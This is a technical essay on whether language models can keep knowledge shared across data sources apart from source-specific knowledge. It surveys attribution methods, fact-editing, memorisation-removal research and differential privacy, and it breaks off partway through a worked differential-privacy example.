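# Separating shared from source-specific knowledge in neural networks

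## What would it mean to separate shared from source-specific knowledge?

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. A training procedure sets these weights by working through examples. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, learn this way from text in a vast number of websites, books and other collections. The finished weights have no labels showing what each collection contributed.

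In a separable architecture, one shared part of the model would learn from all sources and serve every input. Other parts, the source stores, would each hold what one source contributed. A source is the party or collection that a piece of training data comes from, such as a publisher, a hospital, or a dataset. An operator could then switch off a publisher's store without changing the model's grammar or arithmetic. Whether knowledge can be divided this way is a fairly unsettled empirical question, and ordinary training makes that division harder.

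### How training mixes sources

Most language models are transformers. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block and a feed-forward block. The attention block moves information between positions. For each token, it computes how relevant the earlier tokens are and adds a weighted mix of their contents to the token's vector. The feed-forward block then processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a large table of weights, applies a simple function such as setting negative results to zero, and multiplies the result by a second table. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

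Training starts from random weights. The procedure runs a small batch of text through the model and computes the loss, a number for how badly the model predicted the tokens that actually came next. From the loss it computes the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew. Then it moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, write the simplest version of this step as

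new weights = old weights − η · g

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step and g is the sum of the gradients of all the examples in the batch.

In a standard transformer, every token passes through the same attention and feed-forward weights, so training on a sentence from a hospital's notes changes weights that the model also uses for football reports. For example, if the hospital's sentence contributes a change of +0.03 to a weight and a newspaper's sentence in the same batch contributes −0.01, the weight moves by +0.02. The next batch starts from that new value, so the weight holds a running total of the changes, not a record of each source's contribution.

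The mixing is useful. A model that learns verb agreement from newspapers can use it equally well on medical notes, and a model that had to learn English separately from each source would learn it badly from most of them.

### OpenMined's argument

A position paper of 2025, OpenMined's *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, makes this running total its central problem. OpenMined is a non-profit foundation that builds software for querying data without copying it. (The paper's footer names the NeurIPS 2025 conference, which does not by itself show that the conference accepted it.)

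The motive for separating shared from source-specific knowledge is control over which sources contribute to which predictions. An author who lets a model train on her stories supports every prediction it makes, including stories that compete with hers, and her only alternative is to support none. OpenMined calls this all-or-nothing choice "use bundling". It wants data owners to decide which predictions they support and users to decide which sources they rely on, a combination it calls attribution-based control.

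OpenMined expects owners who had such control to release six orders of magnitude more data. Its token counts support a smaller increase. It estimates that people produce 55 quadrillion tokens of text a year, against about 20 trillion in the largest training set, a ratio of 2,750, or about three and a half orders of magnitude. (The same passage puts email and instant messages alone at 1,850 trillion tokens a day, which over a year is twelve times its figure for all human text.) The gap is larger in bytes. OpenMined's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI Through Attribution-Based Control* compares 180–200 zettabytes of digitised data with training sets of hundreds of terabytes, a ratio of hundreds of millions or more. Those bytes include video and duplicate copies, so the ratio is a poor measure of how much new text a model could learn from. None of these figures affects whether separation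 works.

The sums 1 + 6 and 2 + 5 both equal 7, so someone who receives only the 7 cannot tell which pair was added. Training uses addition when it merges features inside the network, sums gradients and updates weights, and OpenMined holds that each of these additions erases the identity of the sources. Concatenation instead writes the inputs side by side, as (1, 6), so deleting the 6 leaves the 1 intact.

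A network that concatenates vectors from different sources still adds their contributions together. Suppose a layer receives a vector a from one source and a vector b from another, side by side. Multiplying the pair by a table of weights gives W₁a + W₂b. Ordinary training merges the sources permanently in the stored weights, whereas here they merge only when somebody asks a question. Because a and b remain separate files, the operator can leave out b and run the question again.

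Nobody would want to keep everything apart in this way, and OpenMined does not propose it. Grammar rules, logical operations and the edges in images turn up across a large share of all data. For these it considers addition suitable, and attribution less important, because they are common tools: "nobody owns English grammar". It contrasts them with information that it calls sparse and tied to particular sources, and gives as examples the capital of France, the rules of chess and a company's proprietary manufacturing process. A network could then have a dense section for the common tools and a sparse section for the rest. The proposal rests on three assumptions, which OpenMined itself says "will require empirical validation":

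1. General separability: a neural network can keep common information apart from source-specific information, and "privacy filters" can do the sorting.
2. Source-specific separability: "Sparse model sections can be further partitioned by source", so that data providers can exercise control over them.
3. Synthesizability: "Dense sections from different sources can be combined efficiently."

The word "dense" in the last item is odd, since the paper has just placed source-specific knowledge in the sparse section. The item probably means that parts belonging to different sources must work together on one query.

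Each assumption can fail while the others hold. A model might store facts separately from grammar but mix the facts from a thousand publishers together, so no single publisher could withdraw its facts. Or it might store each source's facts separately but be unable to answer a question that requires facts from two sources.

OpenMined cites existing techniques as evidence. Differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much one record or source can change a trained model, would keep rare information out of the shared part. Retrieval systems such as RETRO, which look up text in an external database, would supply the source stores. PATE, which trains a separate teacher model on each portion of the data, and methods for merging independently trained models are meant to show that divided parts can still perform well together. None of these systems was built to test the three assumptions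 jointly.

### Is the link to the source really gone?

According to OpenMined's position paper *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)*, ordinary AI systems "mathematically delete information linking source and prediction". It argues that methods for tracing predictions back to training data work poorly because addition has already destroyed the information they are meant to recover.

This goes too far. The 7 on its own does not reveal the 1 and the 6, but a bookkeeper who kept the list can recompute the total without the 6 whenever she likes. A training run is a very long sum, and the developer can keep the list: the data, the order in which training used it, and the random starting point. The effect of a source then has an exact definition. Train once on all the data D, train again on D without the source's data S, and compare:

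effect of removing S = f(model trained on D without S) − f(model trained on D)

Here f is whatever we want to measure, such as the loss on a particular question. The quantity exists even though training adds many updates together. But because the updates are added, we can't read the effect off the finished weights, and retraining a large model once for every source would take far too much compute.

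Influence functions are the usual substitute. They come from robust statistics, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) describes them as estimating how a tiny increase in the importance of one training example would shift a model's parameters and, through them, its predictions. For a training example z and a query q the score is

influence(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇L(z)

The last factor is the gradient of the loss on the training example z. H, the Hessian, describes how the training loss curves around the final weights, and its inverse turns that gradient into an estimate of how far the weights would move if z were removed from the training data. The first factor converts that movement into a change in the loss on the query q. A positive score means the model would do worse on q without z.

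The derivation assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss where the surface curves upward in every direction. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) points out that neural networks usually violate this assumption, because developers stop training before the minimum and the surface is often flat or curves downward in some directions. The standard fixes make the formula computable again but change what it estimates.

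One can avoid the assumption by going back through the training log. Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, does this by using the chain rule to add up, in one backward pass, all the paths along which examples can affect the weights. OpenMined regards going back through the log as hopeless because the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of steps, but MAGIC doesn't have to list them, and the compute it needs grows only slightly faster than the length of the run. To test it, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% portions of the training data, retrained with the same seed and data order, and compared the true losses with the predicted ones. For an image classifier, the rank correlation was 0.96 (1 means the same ordering, 0 means chance), against 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model that they fine-tuned on instructions, it was 0.97, while earlier methods did no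 better than guessing. These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that the information has been deleted. However, accuracy declines as the removed share grows towards 20%, and each query takes as much compute as three to five training runs.

The language models in that test were already pretrained, so it covered only the last and shortest stage of learning. *MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) applied MAGIC to small models trained from scratch on web text and synthetic arithmetic. Over windows of 100 steps, the correlation with real retraining was between 0.86 and 0.99. Over a full run of 30,518 steps, the derivative grew until 44.7% of the scores overflowed. Clipping kept the numbers finite, but the correlation was 0.17 in one run and 0.22 in another, close to chance.

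Lee and colleagues also found that rankings of individual blocks of text did not carry over to a run with a different seed (correlations of 0.09 at most), so which documents mattered depended largely on the seed. Whole families of data had consistent effects. When the worked examples were deleted, the model solved 0 of 200 test problems, compared with 148 after random deletions of the same size. A large and distinctive source may therefore have a stable effect even if its individual documents do not.

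The optimiser, the rule for updating weights, is another source of error. Most tracing methods assume the simple rule given above, but developers mostly use AdamW, which rescales the step for each weight and carries momentum from earlier steps. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, corrected the formula for AdamW and improved the estimates in every setting they tried. Even with the correction, correlations ranged from 0.09, for a small image network with a high learning rate, to 0.84, for GPT-2 with a low one.

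A source is also a group of examples, and the effect of a group is not the sum of its members' effects. If two documents are near-copies, removing one changes almost nothing because the other remains, but removing both may change a lot. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of examples to account for such overlap. On six combinations of dataset and model, all with small classifiers, its estimate tracked the actual effect of removing a group much better than the plain sum did.

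A source's influence can therefore be recovered, so "deleted" is the wrong word, but recovering it takes a lot of computation and is often unreliable over a full training run. OpenMined's practical complaint still holds in this weaker form, because a publisher cannot base a licence on a score that changes with the random seed. Source stores would replace the estimate with an ablation, which means switching off the publisher's part and looking at the answer. Someone would still have to check that the model then behaves like one trained from scratch without the publisher's data (a filtered model), since that data might also have influenced the shared part.

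### Frequent, factual, owned

The argument for a dense and a sparse section merges three distinctions into one: whether information is frequent or rare across sources, whether it is a skill (a way of doing things) or a fact, and whether it is common property or has an owner. English grammar is frequent, a skill and unowned, while a hospital's record of one patient is rare, factual and, in the relevant sense, the hospital's to control. One boundary would serve all purposes if all information fit one of these two patterns.

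OpenMined's own examples don't fit the pattern, because many sources state the capital of France and explain the rules of chess, and nobody owns either. The table adds two harder cases. All the entries are illustrations, and the last column assumes a filter that lets through whatever many sources have in common.

| Example | Sources that carry it | Skill or fact | Owner | Where the filter would put it |
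|---|---|---|---|---|
| English word order | Nearly all | Skill | None | Shared part |
| Capital of France | Very many | Fact | None | Shared part |
| News exclusive copied to a thousand sites | A thousand | Fact | The newspaper, at least for the wording | Shared part |
| Proof technique found in one paper | One | Skill | None | Source store |
| Secret manufacturing process | One | Both | The company | Source store |

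A thousand sites repeat the news exclusive, so the filter treats it as common knowledge and the newspaper cannot withdraw it. Removing the newspaper's own copy would hardly help, for the reason Heo and colleagues give about near-duplicates. The proof technique would be in a single paper's store, so a user who excluded that paper would lose a method of reasoning that no one meant to restrict.

Skills and facts do not come from neatly separate training data either. In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied fifteen grammatical phenomena in small transformers. For each one, they set aside the sentences that contain the construction, used influence functions to pick the 60,000 most influential of the remaining sentences, and retrained without those. Accuracy fell by a median of about 12 percentage points more than when they removed similar random sentences. The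 models had learned each construction partly from sentences that don't contain it. This fits OpenMined's picture of grammar as diffuse and belonging in a shared part.

Even facts, which ought to be more local, are not always tied to the sentences that state them. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on Wikipedia and another on Wikipedia without the sentences that link the two halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland. They also removed sentences that mention only one of the two names, unless the name was very frequent. The first model learned roughly 660 of the 3,221 facts that its corpus supported. The second failed on 261 of those but still answered some 400 correctly. The test was multiple choice, so a model can sometimes find the answer by elimination or from a general sense of which answers are likely. Even so, a publisher that withdrew its articles might find that the model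 still gave the right answer without them.

The same study shows how poorly influence scores identify the passages behind a fact. For one grammatical pattern, sentences like "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten top-ranked training sentences contained the pattern. For facts, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both halves of the fact. With one common method on the Wikipedia model, 66% mentioned only one of the two names. Some of these may have helped, since a model can learn from single mentions which names are likely answers, but they would be a poor basis for paying the source that reported the fact.

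OpenMined calls information "sparse" when it occurs rarely in the data, but a section of a network is usually called sparse when only a few of its weights are active for any one input. One kind of sparsity does not imply the other. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small router sends each token to a few of many feed-forward blocks. A block that runs only on digits would be idle most of the time, yet what it learned about arithmetic could come from every source in the corpus. In a standard transformer, a phone number from a single web page can be stored in weights that take part in every computation. Making a network sparsely active therefore does not create a part that a publisher can withdraw. For that, the training procedure has to tie particular weights to the publisher's data and keep the same information from being stored elsewhere.

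## Do ordinary language models already keep facts apart from reasoning?

Ordinary language models keep facts apart from reasoning to some degree. Researchers can edit a trained model so that it recites almost none of the text it had memorised but solves logic puzzles about as well as before. However, the same edit lowers the model's accuracy on school arithmetic by a third, and it cannot isolate what the model learned from one publisher. The idea that facts are stored in their own part of the network dates from about 2020, and its early versions were stronger than later work supports.

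### Feed-forward layers as memories

The idea started with the feed-forward block, which holds about two-thirds of a transformer's weights. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed reading its two tables of weights as a memory. Leaving out small constants, the block computes

FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the vector for one token and f sets negative numbers to zero. Each row of K is a "key" and the matching row of V is its "value". The block measures how well x fits every key, then adds up the values in proportion to the fit. One key with its value makes up one neuron.

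Geva and colleagues studied what the keys respond to in a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They drew 160 of its 65,536 keys at random and found the 25 training passages that best matched each key. Graduate students identified at least one recognisable pattern for every key. These were mostly surface patterns in the lower layers, such as passages ending in the word "substitutes", and more often topics in the upper layers, such as television shows.

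Other results from the same study make it hard to treat each neuron as a separate record. The students found an average of 3.6 patterns per key. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, so the block works like a memory whose output combines hundreds of entries. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top prediction differed from that of every individual neuron.

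Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, searched for the neurons behind individual facts in BERT, an early transformer that fills in blanks. Given "The capital of Ireland is ___", they raised each neuron from zero to its normal activation w̄ and added up the effect on the probability P of the answer "Dublin":

attribution = w̄ · ∫₀¹ (∂P(αw̄)/∂w) dα

They repeated this for several phrasings of each fact and kept the neurons that scored highly on most of them, assuming the others were responding to the wording. This left about four neurons per fact. Switching them off lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activation raised it by 31%. Facts about different relations, such as a capital and a birthplace, shared almost no neurons.

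The figure of four is weak evidence about BERT, because Dai, Dong and colleagues adjusted their threshold until the average number of neurons per fact fell between two and five. The 29% drop is more informative, because it means the model kept most of its confidence in the right answer with its "knowledge neurons" off. Much of what supported that answer therefore lay elsewhere in the model.

### Editing a fact does not show where it was

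Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) went further in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* and rewrote individual facts. They first used causal tracing, which adds noise to the name of the subject so that the model loses the answer. It then restores the original internal vectors one at a time to see which bring the answer back. The tracing pointed to feed-forward blocks in the middle layers. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), changes the second table W of one such block.

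Suppose the model should answer "England" where it now answers "France". ROME records the vector k* that enters W when the model reads the subject's name. It then searches for an output v* that would make the model answer "England", and updates the table:

W′ = W + (v* − W k*) uᵀ, with u chosen so that uᵀk* = 1

Multiplying W′ by k* gives exactly v*. For any other input k, the output shifts by (v* − W k*) · (uᵀk), so the edit has little effect on other facts when uᵀk is close to zero. ROME uses statistics from a large body of text to choose a u that keeps uᵀk small for most inputs.

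Meng and colleagues tested the method on 7,500 facts in GPT-2 XL and 2,000 in GPT-J. It did well on two requirements that are hard to meet together, carrying the new answer over to other phrasings and leaving answers about unrelated subjects unchanged. Ordinary fine-tuning of GPT-J also installed the new fact every time, but the fine-tuned model gave wrong answers to nearly 90% of the prompts about neighbouring subjects. Edits generalised best around the 18th layer, in the region the tracing had indicated, which Meng and colleagues took as evidence that they had found where the model stores facts.

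In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing results for individual facts. They found that the tracing result for a fact was no useful guide to which layer would be best to edit. Edits could succeed in layers where tracing showed no sign of the fact.

This is less surprising given how ROME works. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which applies ROME to a non-transformer language model called Mamba, explains that the method starts from the observation that any linear table can act as a store of keys and values. Each layer adds its output to a running vector, so a strong enough addition at any of several layers can override what the rest of the network supplies. A successful edit therefore shows that the table can control the answer, but not that training had stored the fact there.

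ROME also would not let a publisher withdraw its contribution, because someone has to specify each fact and supply a replacement, and the old fact may remain in the model. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) identifies the edited layer from the simple mathematical form of ROME's update, but ordinary training doesn't leave such a pattern.

### Many features in one neuron

The 3.6 patterns per key are an example of a wider problem called superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so one neuron helps represent several unrelated features. A layer with d neurons has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles, and a network can use those if few features are active at once.

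Suppose two neurons represent three features as the vectors (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), spaced 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is active, the dot products of the layer's state with the three vectors are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Setting negative numbers to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which correctly identifies the active feature. Deleting the second neuron preserves the first feature, but the other two both become (−0.5, 0), so later layers can't distinguish them. If one of those two came from a hospital and the other from a newspaper, deleting either neuron would not remove the hospital's feature alone.

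In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks that packed features together in this way, and found that the packing grew denser as the features became rarer. Information that only one source holds is rare almost by definition, so a network is especially likely to pack it in with other features, which makes it harder to separate after training.

A sparse autoencoder can separate many of the features that superposition mixes together in a layer. It is a second network that re-expresses the layer's activity using many more units, with only a few active at a time. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) returns to Geva's reading of the feed-forward block and argues that the original neurons are nearly as easy to interpret as those units. But a neuron that a person can label may still carry contributions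 from many sources, so a cut that separates knowledge would probably have to follow directions that span many neurons.

### Sorting weights by curvature

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues, 2025) makes a separation of this kind using curvature, which measures how sharply the loss bends when the weights move in a given direction. Earlier work had found that memorised examples have high curvature, because a small change to the weights is enough to break an exact recitation. Merullo and colleagues noticed that memorisation is instead associated with low curvature when one averages over many examples.

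In an invented example with a million training texts, one direction in the weights has curvature 100 for a single memorised text and 0 for all the others, so its average curvature is 0.0001. Another direction has curvature 1 for every text, so its average is 1. Sorting directions by average curvature should therefore put those that many texts share at the top and those used to memorise single texts at the bottom, without needing labels for which texts the model memorised.

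Computing the full curvature of a large model is out of reach, so they used an approximation called K-FAC. For each table W they ran about 20 million tokens through the model and recorded the vectors a entering the table and the gradients g at its output. The curvature is then roughly

F ≈ G ⊗ A, where A is the average of aaᵀ and G is the average of ggᵀ

The symbol ⊗ means that every entry of one table multiplies every entry of the other. The small table G has natural directions (eigenvectors) uᵢ with strengths λᵢ, and A has directions vⱼ with strengths μⱼ. Each pair of uᵢ and vⱼ defines one component of W, with size Cᵢⱼ = uᵢᵀ W vⱼ and estimated curvature λᵢμⱼ. The edit keeps the highest-curvature components that together account for 60% of the total curvature, sets the rest to zero and rebuilds W. Merullo and colleagues did this to two of the three feed-forward tables in layers 23, 24 and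 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a model whose training data is public.

To test memorisation, they collected passages from the training data that the model continued word for word for 48 tokens after a 64-token opening. They also collected famous historical quotations that it could finish. The table shows what happened to these and to some other tasks.

| Task | Before the edit (%) | After the edit (%) | Share kept |
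|---|---|---|---|
| Reciting training passages | 99.9 | 3.4 | 3% |
| Finishing historical quotations | 99.9 | 16.1 | 16% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2 | 11.6 | 40% |
| School word problems (GSM8K) | 67.5 | 44.7 | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7 | 59.8 | 74% |
| Trivia from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0 | 64.8 | 83% |
| Trivia with the relevant page supplied | 76.0 | 72.0 | 95% |
| Formal fallacies | 54.0 | 52.0 | 96% |
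| Boolean expressions | 76.4 | 81.2 | 106% |

The shares are not strictly comparable, because a model that guessed at every true-or-false expression would still keep about 65% of the original score on that task. Even so, the edit sharply reduced recitation and weakened recall from memory, while the model could still answer questions from text it was given and follow logical rules. The edit also weakened the model more generally, raising perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by 20%.

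Curvature may matter less than these results suggest. Merullo and colleagues also tried a simpler edit, which sorts the components of a table by how strongly they amplify their input (singular value decomposition). This edit cut recitation to 3.0% for the training passages and 17.5% for the quotations, with slightly better perplexity. Curvature had a clearer advantage in an image classifier trained with 10% wrong labels. After the curvature edit, the classifier gave the correct label for 66.5% of the mislabelled images, compared with 58.9% after the simpler edit.

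The arithmetic result fits poorly with the hypothesis of a shared part and source stores. Addition is common knowledge that belongs to no particular source, so it should be in the shared part, yet the edit damaged it more than it damaged recall of facts. In one word problem, the edited model wrote out the same reasoning as the original, reached the sum 20 + 80 + 160, and gave 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues cannot say whether the model had memorised sums or exact calculation relies on delicate, rarely used directions.

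The edit also affected some kinds of facts more than others. Accuracy on the most common kinds, such as a country's largest city, hardly changed, while accuracy on who runs a given company fell by 78% relative to the original. The edit seems to separate weights that many inputs use from weights that few inputs use. This is close to OpenMined's distinction between dense and sparse information, but it differs from the distinction between reasoning and facts and is unrelated to ownership. Merullo and colleagues don't claim to have removed memories permanently, and they expect that further training could bring some of them back.

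A follow-up from October 2026 narrows the result further. In *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026) computed the exact curvature of each layer in a small image classifier whose training set included 500 images of pure noise with random labels. In the first layer, keeping only the top 45 or so directions preserved nearly all the accuracy on real photographs, while accuracy on the noise images fell below 30%. In the last layer, the two accuracies rose and fell together however many directions were kept.

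The separation also depended on the data used to measure curvature. Bernstein and colleagues trained a second classifier with 10% of the labels corrupted. When they measured curvature on correctly labelled images only, the top directions across the network favoured the true task. When they used the full training set, the network-wide separation broke down, though some individual layers still showed it. An operator would therefore do best to measure curvature on a clean sample of what counts as common knowledge, but choosing that sample is a large part of the original problem. The method also removes memorised material in bulk, regardless of its source, and Bernstein and colleagues add that it cannot make a network forget individual examples.

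### Reciting a text takes general skill

Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, found that a model's ability to recite a text isn't cleanly separate from its other abilities. A source store holding a publisher's text may therefore not account for all of the model's ability to recite it, as it ideally would. They took partly trained versions of Pythia, a family of open models, and continued the training twice on nearly identical data. Only one run included a set of new passages, repeated at intervals. The model from the other run shows what the first would have been like without those passages.

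The second model, which had not seen the text, correctly predicted about 25% of 2,000 tokens that the first model recited from memory. Any competent model could have supplied these. For the remaining tokens, Huang and colleagues copied internal vectors from the first model into the second. Copying a block's output sometimes made the second model produce the next memorised token. In most layers, more than half of this effect remained when they copied only the block's input and used the second model's own weights to compute the output. Copying from a single place almost never produced four memorised tokens in a row, so no single component held the text.

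Better models also memorised more. Later versions of the same model reproduced longer passages after the same number of repetitions. They also usually reproduced more of ordinary prose than of the same tokens in shuffled order. If models stored memorised text separately from their general language ability, neither that ability nor the order of the tokens should matter much.

Huang and colleagues conclude that memorised text will be very hard to isolate without damaging the model, but a year later Merullo and colleagues suppressed most of it with moderate damage to the model. They could both be right if reciting a passage uses widely used weights for the predictable words and rarely used weights for the unpredictable ones. Removing the rarely used weights would then stop an exact recitation at the first surprising word but leave the model able to rebuild parts of the passage. When Merullo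 and colleagues shifted the starting point of their prompts, a test they adapted from Huang and colleagues, the edited model's longest exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. If a model can still partly complete a publisher's sentences after the publisher's text is withdrawn, that therefore doesn't prove leakage, because a model trained without the text might do the same.

Facts and language patterns also affect each other while a model is learning them. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) trained tiny transformers on artificial sequences in which pairs of tokens (the "facts") appeared inside ten kinds of background pattern. When either the facts or the patterns were made more complex, the models learned both more slowly. When each fact appeared in only one or two kinds of background, some models could not recall it in a new kind, however long they trained. In some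 set-ups, they also reproduced the background patterns badly. Similarly, if only one source reports a fact, and does so in a single house style, a model may learn the fact as part of the style. That would make the fact hard to move into a store that other parts of the network can use.

### Does reasoning need stored facts?

If reasoning depended on a large stock of memorised facts, a small shared part would reason badly, and separating it from source-specific knowledge would be pointless. Comparing models of different sizes gives a first indication of whether it does. Collado-Montañez, Ureña-López and Montejo-Ráez (2025), in *Towards Fundamental Language Models*, tested 23 open models, from 135 million to 32 billion weights, on language skills and on facts recalled from memory. As size grew (on a logarithmic scale), factual recall rose about twice as fast as language skill. This somewhat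 overstates the difference, because most of the language tests offer two choices, so guessing scores about 50% and leaves less room to improve. The models also come from different developers and were trained on different data. Still, the result fits the view that much of the extra capacity in large models is used to memorise facts.

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis et al., 2024) used influence functions to rank documents from a 2.5-billion-token sample of the pretraining data by their effect on two models' answers to factual questions and simple mathematical problems. Each factual answer depended largely on its own set of documents, and the top-ranked ones often contained the answer. For mathematical problems of the same type, the same documents tended to influence the answers to different problems, even though the numbers differed. The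 top-ranked documents for these problems seldom contained the answer, but many showed how to carry out the procedure, in formulas or in code.

This is some of the best evidence that reasoning draws on something shared. But influence scores are as unreliable here as elsewhere. The finding is also about documents, not weights, so a procedure learned from many sources could still be stored in the same weights as a fact learned from one.

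Reasoning often requires combining facts, which ordinary language models can fail to do when they learned the facts separately. In *The Two-Hop Curse*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned language models on invented facts in separate documents, such as who a fictional person's spouse is and where that spouse was born. They then asked for the birthplace of the person's spouse. The models knew both facts and could answer if they wrote out the intermediate step, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer at once. They did much better when both facts had appeared in the same training document or in the prompt. However, a later version of the paper reports that models could combine an invented fact with one they already knew from pretraining.

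This raises a concern about synthesizability for source stores. Even when both facts are in the same set of weights, a model may fail to connect them without writing out the intermediate steps, and putting them in separate stores is unlikely to make that easier. The successful cases suggest having the model write down what it gets from the first store before it consults the second, or placing both facts in the prompt. Merullo's edited model could still answer from a supplied page, which also supports this approach.

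The most recent evidence that a model can reason well with comparatively little factual training comes from *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026). The model has one billion weights and two modules that it runs repeatedly, one updating quickly and the other slowly. Wang and colleagues trained it on 40 billion distinct tokens of questions and answers, whereas comparable models were trained on trillions of tokens of general text. On two mathematics tests, it scores 84.5% on GSM8K and 56.2% on the harder MATH. Olmo3 7B, a conventional model with seven times as many weights, scores 75.5% and 40.0%. But Olmo3 does better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many subjects, scoring 65.8% to HRM-Text's 60.7%. Wang and colleagues interpret this pattern as a step towards "partially decoupling factual coverage from reasoning computation".

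HRM-Text's scores do not show that it keeps facts apart from reasoning. It has no separate store of facts that an operator could switch off, and any facts it has learned are in the same weights that do the mathematics. Its two modules update at different rates, but the paper reports no experiment linking facts to one and reasoning to the other. When Wang and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer of the same size with the same objective and matched compute, it scored 7.6 points lower on MMLU, 9.5 lower on GSM8K and 7.8 lower on MATH. The new design thus helped with knowledge about as much as with mathematics. The strong mathematics scores also owe something to the training material, which includes several large collections of mathematical exercises. The material also includes a large body of rewritten Wikipedia text, so the model was trained on facts too.

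HRM-Text suggests that a small model can learn to reason from far less text than developers usually use. Wang and colleagues leave open whether such a model could keep its facts in a separate store and still reason as well after an operator removed them. They defer that question to future systems that would add retrieval or a learned memory such as Engram.

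## Can differential privacy filter out what only one source knows?

OpenMined proposes differential privacy as the filter for the shared part and argues that its mechanisms "naturally filter out information unique to specific sources". They can do so if the developer protects whole sources and adds enough noise. But whether information gets through depends on how many sources share it, so the filter blocks rare skills along with rare facts. In addition, the best-known privately trained language model protects units far smaller than a source.

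### What the guarantee limits

Differential privacy compares what a training procedure would produce from two datasets that differ by one protected unit. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the standard definition. A randomised procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two such datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible outcomes,

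Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget means a stricter limit. The number δ is a small allowance for cases where the limit fails.

Suppose that a model trained without a hospital's data would answer some question about the hospital correctly by luck with probability 1 in 10,000. If ε is 2, then e^ε is about 7.4, so adding the hospital's data can raise that probability to at most about 7.4 in 10,000. If ε is 10, then e^ε is about 22,000 and the upper limit is more than 1, so it doesn't constrain the probability.

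With a small ε, the shared part is close to a filtered model for every protected unit at once. The inequality limits how much the hospital's data can affect the shared part, so nobody has to retrain it without those data to check. None of the attribution methods described earlier provides this guarantee.

But what differential privacy filters out depends on the unit it protects. For Abadi and colleagues, that unit was one image with its label. If a hospital contributes k records, a record-level budget of ε becomes kε for the hospital (in the simplest case, where δ is zero). With ε = 2 and 1,000 records, the hospital's budget is 2,000, which is too large to limit anything in practice. A treatment that the hospital mentions in all 1,000 records could therefore enter the shared part without violating the guarantee. *Mind the Privacy Unit!* (Chua, Huang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point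 about people, noting that protecting each record protects users unevenly when some contribute more records than others. Filtering out what only one source knows requires a definition in which the two datasets differ by everything that source contributed.

### How private training works

A developer could try adding noise to the finished weights. But there is generally no useful bound on how much those weights depend on one example, and enough noise for the worst case would ruin the model. Abadi and colleagues therefore limit each example's influence during training, in a method known as DP-SGD. Each step goes as follows:

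1. Compute. Draw a random group of about L examples and compute the gradient gᵢ of each one separately.
2. Clip. Shrink any gradient longer than a fixed length C: ḡᵢ = gᵢ / max(1, ‖gᵢ‖/C). No single example can now move the weights by more than a known amount.
3. Add noise. Sum the clipped gradients, add random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divide by L.
4. Update the weights with the result, and add the step's privacy cost to a running total.

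The last step matters because each use of the data reveals a little more about it. Abadi and colleagues devised a way to calculate a tighter bound on the total privacy loss. In their example, each step samples 1% of the data, σ is 4 and training runs for 10,000 steps. The older method gives ε ≈ 9.34 for this run, and theirs gives ε ≈ 1.26. The training is identical, so a stated privacy budget depends partly on how tight a bound the available proof gives.

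To protect whole sources, the developer would sample sources instead of examples, combine the gradients from all of a source's text, and clip the combined gradient. Wikipedia and a one-page blog would then have the same maximum influence on each training step.

### A worked example

For illustration, suppose that every source takes part in every step, that each source's contribution has a maximum size of 1, and that the noise per step is 50. Suppose also that m sources put their full contribution at every step into one feature, meaning one direction in the weights.

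After 10,000 steps the pushes add up to m × 10,000. The noise partly cancels itself out, so it grows only with the square root of the number of steps, to 50 × 100 = 5,000. The feature's score, its signal divided by the accumulated noise, is

score = (m × 10,000) / (50 × 100) = m × 100/50 = 2m

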